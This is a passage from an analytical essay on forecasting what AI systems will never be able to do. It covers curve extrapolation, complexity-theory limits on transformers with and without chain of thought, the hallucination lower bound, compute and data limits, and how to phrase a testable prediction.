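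The check is much weaker if the log-probability can rise for unrelated reasons, for example because wrong answers gain probability just as fast as right ones. If it also rose in 60 percent of the cases where the model never gains the ability, a rise would lower the probability of "never" only to 53 percent.

A curve that has climbed and is now levelling off is better evidence of a limit than one that has stayed at chance. If four generations of models score 40, 60, 70 and 75 percent, each gain is half the previous one, which suggests a ceiling of 80 percent. Exceeding it would take some new way of doing the task. But small errors in the scores can change the estimated ceiling a lot, just as Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when extrapolating loss. If the last score had been 77, a difference that luck could easily produce on a test of 1,000 questions, the last gain would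 be 70 percent of the one before, and continuing at that ratio would put the ceiling at about 93 percent.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A proof of a limit doesn't depend on past scores. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

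The proof uses the fact that a transformer with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or a million. Within each round, it can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, which is why it trains efficiently on large clusters of chips. But some problems seem to need a series of steps that each depend on the last, and the series gets longer as the input does. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations, planning, and satisfiability (determining whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true). They suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would face similar restrictions, and call this a potential weakness of scaling.

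The theorem holds however much a model is trained, so a sudden gain can't refute it. But a sudden gain could undermine what people infer from it. The theorem applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a model may still handle all the cases anyone cares about. It also concerns only exact solutions, and it doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as chatbots do when they write.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what that last exception is worth. The answer depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n:

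| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, if anything |
| Proportional to n | Also anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do while reading the input once |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises results showing that transformers can simulate any computer program if there is no cap on intermediate tokens. These results assume a somewhat idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable parameters exist, which training might never find. The computation can also be very long. Checking whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another takes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the square of the input length, so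 an input of 10,000 tokens might need something like 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves expect long chains of this kind to be impractical with a large model, though possible in principle.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely real networks follow the theory. In its hardest task, the model must give the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60. Guessing is right one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right at every list length tested, from 8 to 128. Erasing those notes just before the answer reduced accuracy to chance. Transformers trained without notes succeeded only on short lists, though deeper ones could handle longer lists.

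That last result shows how a theorem can remain true despite a sudden gain. If a benchmark used lists of 20 rearrangements, scores might jump when developers added enough layers, but the new model would still fail on long enough lists. Erasing the written reasoning also lowered the scores of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points on competition mathematics and similar problems. Nobody knows the theoretical ceiling for those tests, though, so the drop shows that the models relied on their written reasoning but doesn't prove that they needed it.

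GPT-4's failures at long multiplication don't follow from the theorem, because multiplying two whole numbers is in TC⁰. Dziri and colleagues took those failures as a possible sign of an inherent limit.

Merrill and Sabharwal's list of unsolvable problems also rested on conjectures that were unproved when they wrote, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Experts are very confident in such conjectures, but results in 2026 gave reason to doubt that kind of confidence. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, reports that models from two companies independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed for the hardest satisfiability problems must grow exponentially with their size. A month later, an OpenAI proof established that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to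 the power 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the power was 2, though he saw no strong argument for it.

The experts had been too pessimistic about satisfiability and too optimistic about matrices. Neither result affects the conjectures about TC⁰, and other conjectured limits have held. AI systems proved one of them, VP ≠ VNP, in the same week as the matrix result. Aaronson now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Such a proof would make the satisfiability entry on Merrill and Sabharwal's list unconditional, since TC⁰ lies inside P. A predicted limit that still depends on a conjecture should be stated with some of that conjecture's uncertainty.

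### The theorem about made-up facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of limit, on "hallucinations", or plausible falsehoods. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20 percent of further birthday questions of the same kind will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model that always answers will get nearly all of those questions wrong.

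Kalai and colleagues showed that, for arbitrary facts like these, a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. This lower bound applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising the pretraining loss tends to produce calibration. The bound doesn't depend on the transformer or on next-token prediction. A sudden gain wouldn't lower it, because a larger model has nothing more to learn about these facts from the same data.

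But a model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a list of stored answers and a calculator, and declined every other question, would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. They therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist after post-training largely because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know," so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that doesn't.

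One proposal is for tests to announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" earns 0, then a model that is 80 percent sure should expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), whereas one that is 95 percent sure should expect to gain half a point. No theorem settles whether companies will adopt such tests, because that depends on their incentives. Guessing rates among current models range from 4 to 59 percent, as one would expect if post-training causes much of the difference.

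OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, although heise online's *OpenAI Paper* reported that, according to OpenAI, they can't be avoided. OpenAI's text does assert a limit on accuracy, which will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

Even the word "hallucination" can mislead. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so a correct proof of a new theorem would count as a hallucination. A reader who wants to know whether chatbots will stop inventing court cases has to check how a proof defines hallucination before drawing conclusions from it.

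### Running out of money or text

Other predictions rest on the claim that more scale would help but nobody will be able to supply it. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) collected 1,058 papers and compared results with the computing they required. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, computing rose as about the ninth power of performance (95 percent interval from 7 to 13.9), so halving the error rate would take about 500 times as much computing. Their theoretical argument suggested that the best possible rate might be a fourth power, which would mean 16 times as much. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable.

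Thompson and colleagues expected continued progress to require far more efficient methods, either within deep learning or outside it, so the arrival of such methods would support their prediction. Quoting them as having predicted that deep learning would stall omits this condition. Their data suggested that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, algorithms alone would supply the factor of 500 in about eight years, although Thompson and colleagues doubted that the estimate held at the cutting edge.

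Sudden gains do bear on one step of this kind of argument, because a useful ability may not take much more computing even when a large cut in error does. On the ninth-power curve, cutting the error rate by a tenth takes only about 2.6 times as much computing. If that cut happens to make a system reliable enough for people to depend on, the ability arrives suddenly and with relatively little extra computing, even though halving the error rate remains out of reach.

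Training data may run short before money does. In a later revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Filtering out poor text leaves 10 to 40 percent of that, but training on the same text several times makes up for much of the loss, giving an estimated effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, they would reach the size of the effective stock in a little over four years, which gives a median date of 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

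A model trained on the whole stock of human text, with Chinchilla's ratio of data to model size, would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This limit applies only to human text, and Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers might continue past it with machine-generated text, data from other domains, or methods that learn more from each token. Reinforcement learning has since made models much more capable without much more human text.

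Resource limits are most useful when combined with the other evidence. They narrow the range of scales at which a method could succeed, though they don't show that it can't do the task. The analyst in the worked example, after seeing failure up to 10²⁴ FLOP, still gives 40 percent to eventual success. If money or data ran out at 10²⁶ FLOP, only half of that probability would fall within reach, so the analyst would give 80 percent to "not with the resources available". For most practical purposes, that prediction is equivalent to "never" as long as the resource estimate holds.

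### Claims about understanding

Some sceptics argue that machines lack something essential to intelligence, however well they score on tests. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and on practical know-how that nobody can write down as rules. His main target was programs built from explicit rules, so it's unclear how much of his argument applies to networks that learn from examples. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the mind is a kind of complex system that mathematics can't model well enough for a computer to reproduce it.

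A jump in test scores refutes such a view only if the view implied that the scores would stay low. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, predict that machines will not master human language, and that prediction could be proved wrong once someone defines mastery. If it were, they would have to give up either their premise about complex systems or the inference from it to the prediction.

Krakauer and colleagues make a claim that is compatible with almost any score. They distinguish capability from intelligence, by which they mean solving a wide range of problems with a few ideas carried over by analogy. A calculator has capability without intelligence, and a gifted mathematician is more than a large collection of calculators. They expect language models to surpass humans in many abilities, as calculators already do in arithmetic, so the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't contradict them.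 Evidence about how the model found the proof would count against them if, for example, it showed that the model had reused a small number of general ideas across many problems.

Whether AI systems understand in this sense may well be an important question, but an employer or a government can't use the answer to predict what the systems will be able to do unless someone also shows that the task requires such understanding. Past jumps in capability are a good reason to ask for that argument, though they aren't evidence that the systems understand.

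### The objection cuts both ways

The objection from non-linearity removes a bad argument that an ability will never arrive, but it doesn't show that any particular ability will. PaLM rose above chance on 42 tasks that earlier models had failed, but it stayed at chance on 45 others. Someone who says that scientific judgment may appear suddenly because arithmetic did is ignoring the tasks on which PaLM stayed at chance.

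A sudden gain also weakens optimistic forecasts, because a curve that can turn upwards without warning can also flatten that way. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly up to GPT-4 and then hardly moved for almost three years, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier points. An optimist who dismisses flat curves as uninformative can't then treat a steep one as a reliable forecast. A steep curve is somewhat more informative, since it proves that the method can do at least part of the task, but predicting how far the method will go still requires extrapolation.

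Another problem with "it may yet emerge" is that no failure can count against it unless it sets an upper limit on the compute required. For the analyst who put the threshold between 10²² and 10²⁸ FLOP, failure all the way to 10²⁸ would have raised the probability of "never" to 100 percent. If the analyst then extends the range to 10³⁴, that probability drops back to 67 percent, and the analyst could extend the range again after failure at 10³⁴.

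Sceptics can do something similar. When a model passes the test, they can reply that the test didn't measure real reasoning, or that a model with reinforcement learning no longer counts as the same method. Either reply may be correct, and the second is fair for Chollet's prediction about scaling up language models. But if sceptics decide what counts as the method only after seeing the result, their prediction couldn't have been proved wrong either.

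### What a testable prediction has to specify

A scale or a date is the most important thing to add, and it isn't enough. The prediction should also fix:

- the task, the scoring rule and the success rate that would count
- what the training may include, such as reinforcement learning or practice on the task itself
- what the model may use when it answers, such as written steps, code or a search engine
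- how hard people have to try, meaning how many prompts, attempts and training runs
- how confident the forecaster is.

Here is an example: "Before 2030, no transformer trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP will correctly multiply more than half of 1,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers when it must answer immediately, without written steps or code. Any training method is allowed, and any training run counts. Testers may use the best of ten agreed prompts. The probability that this prediction holds is 80 percent."

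The prediction is already false if the model can run code. If it can use neither code nor written steps, the prediction is a real forecast, but it has to rest on past scores, because a single pass can in theory do multiplication. A sudden gain could therefore prove it wrong. If the forecaster had instead predicted that the model would fail to work out the combined effect of a million rearrangements, the theorem about single passes would be a much better reason for the forecast, and 80 percent confidence would probably be too low.
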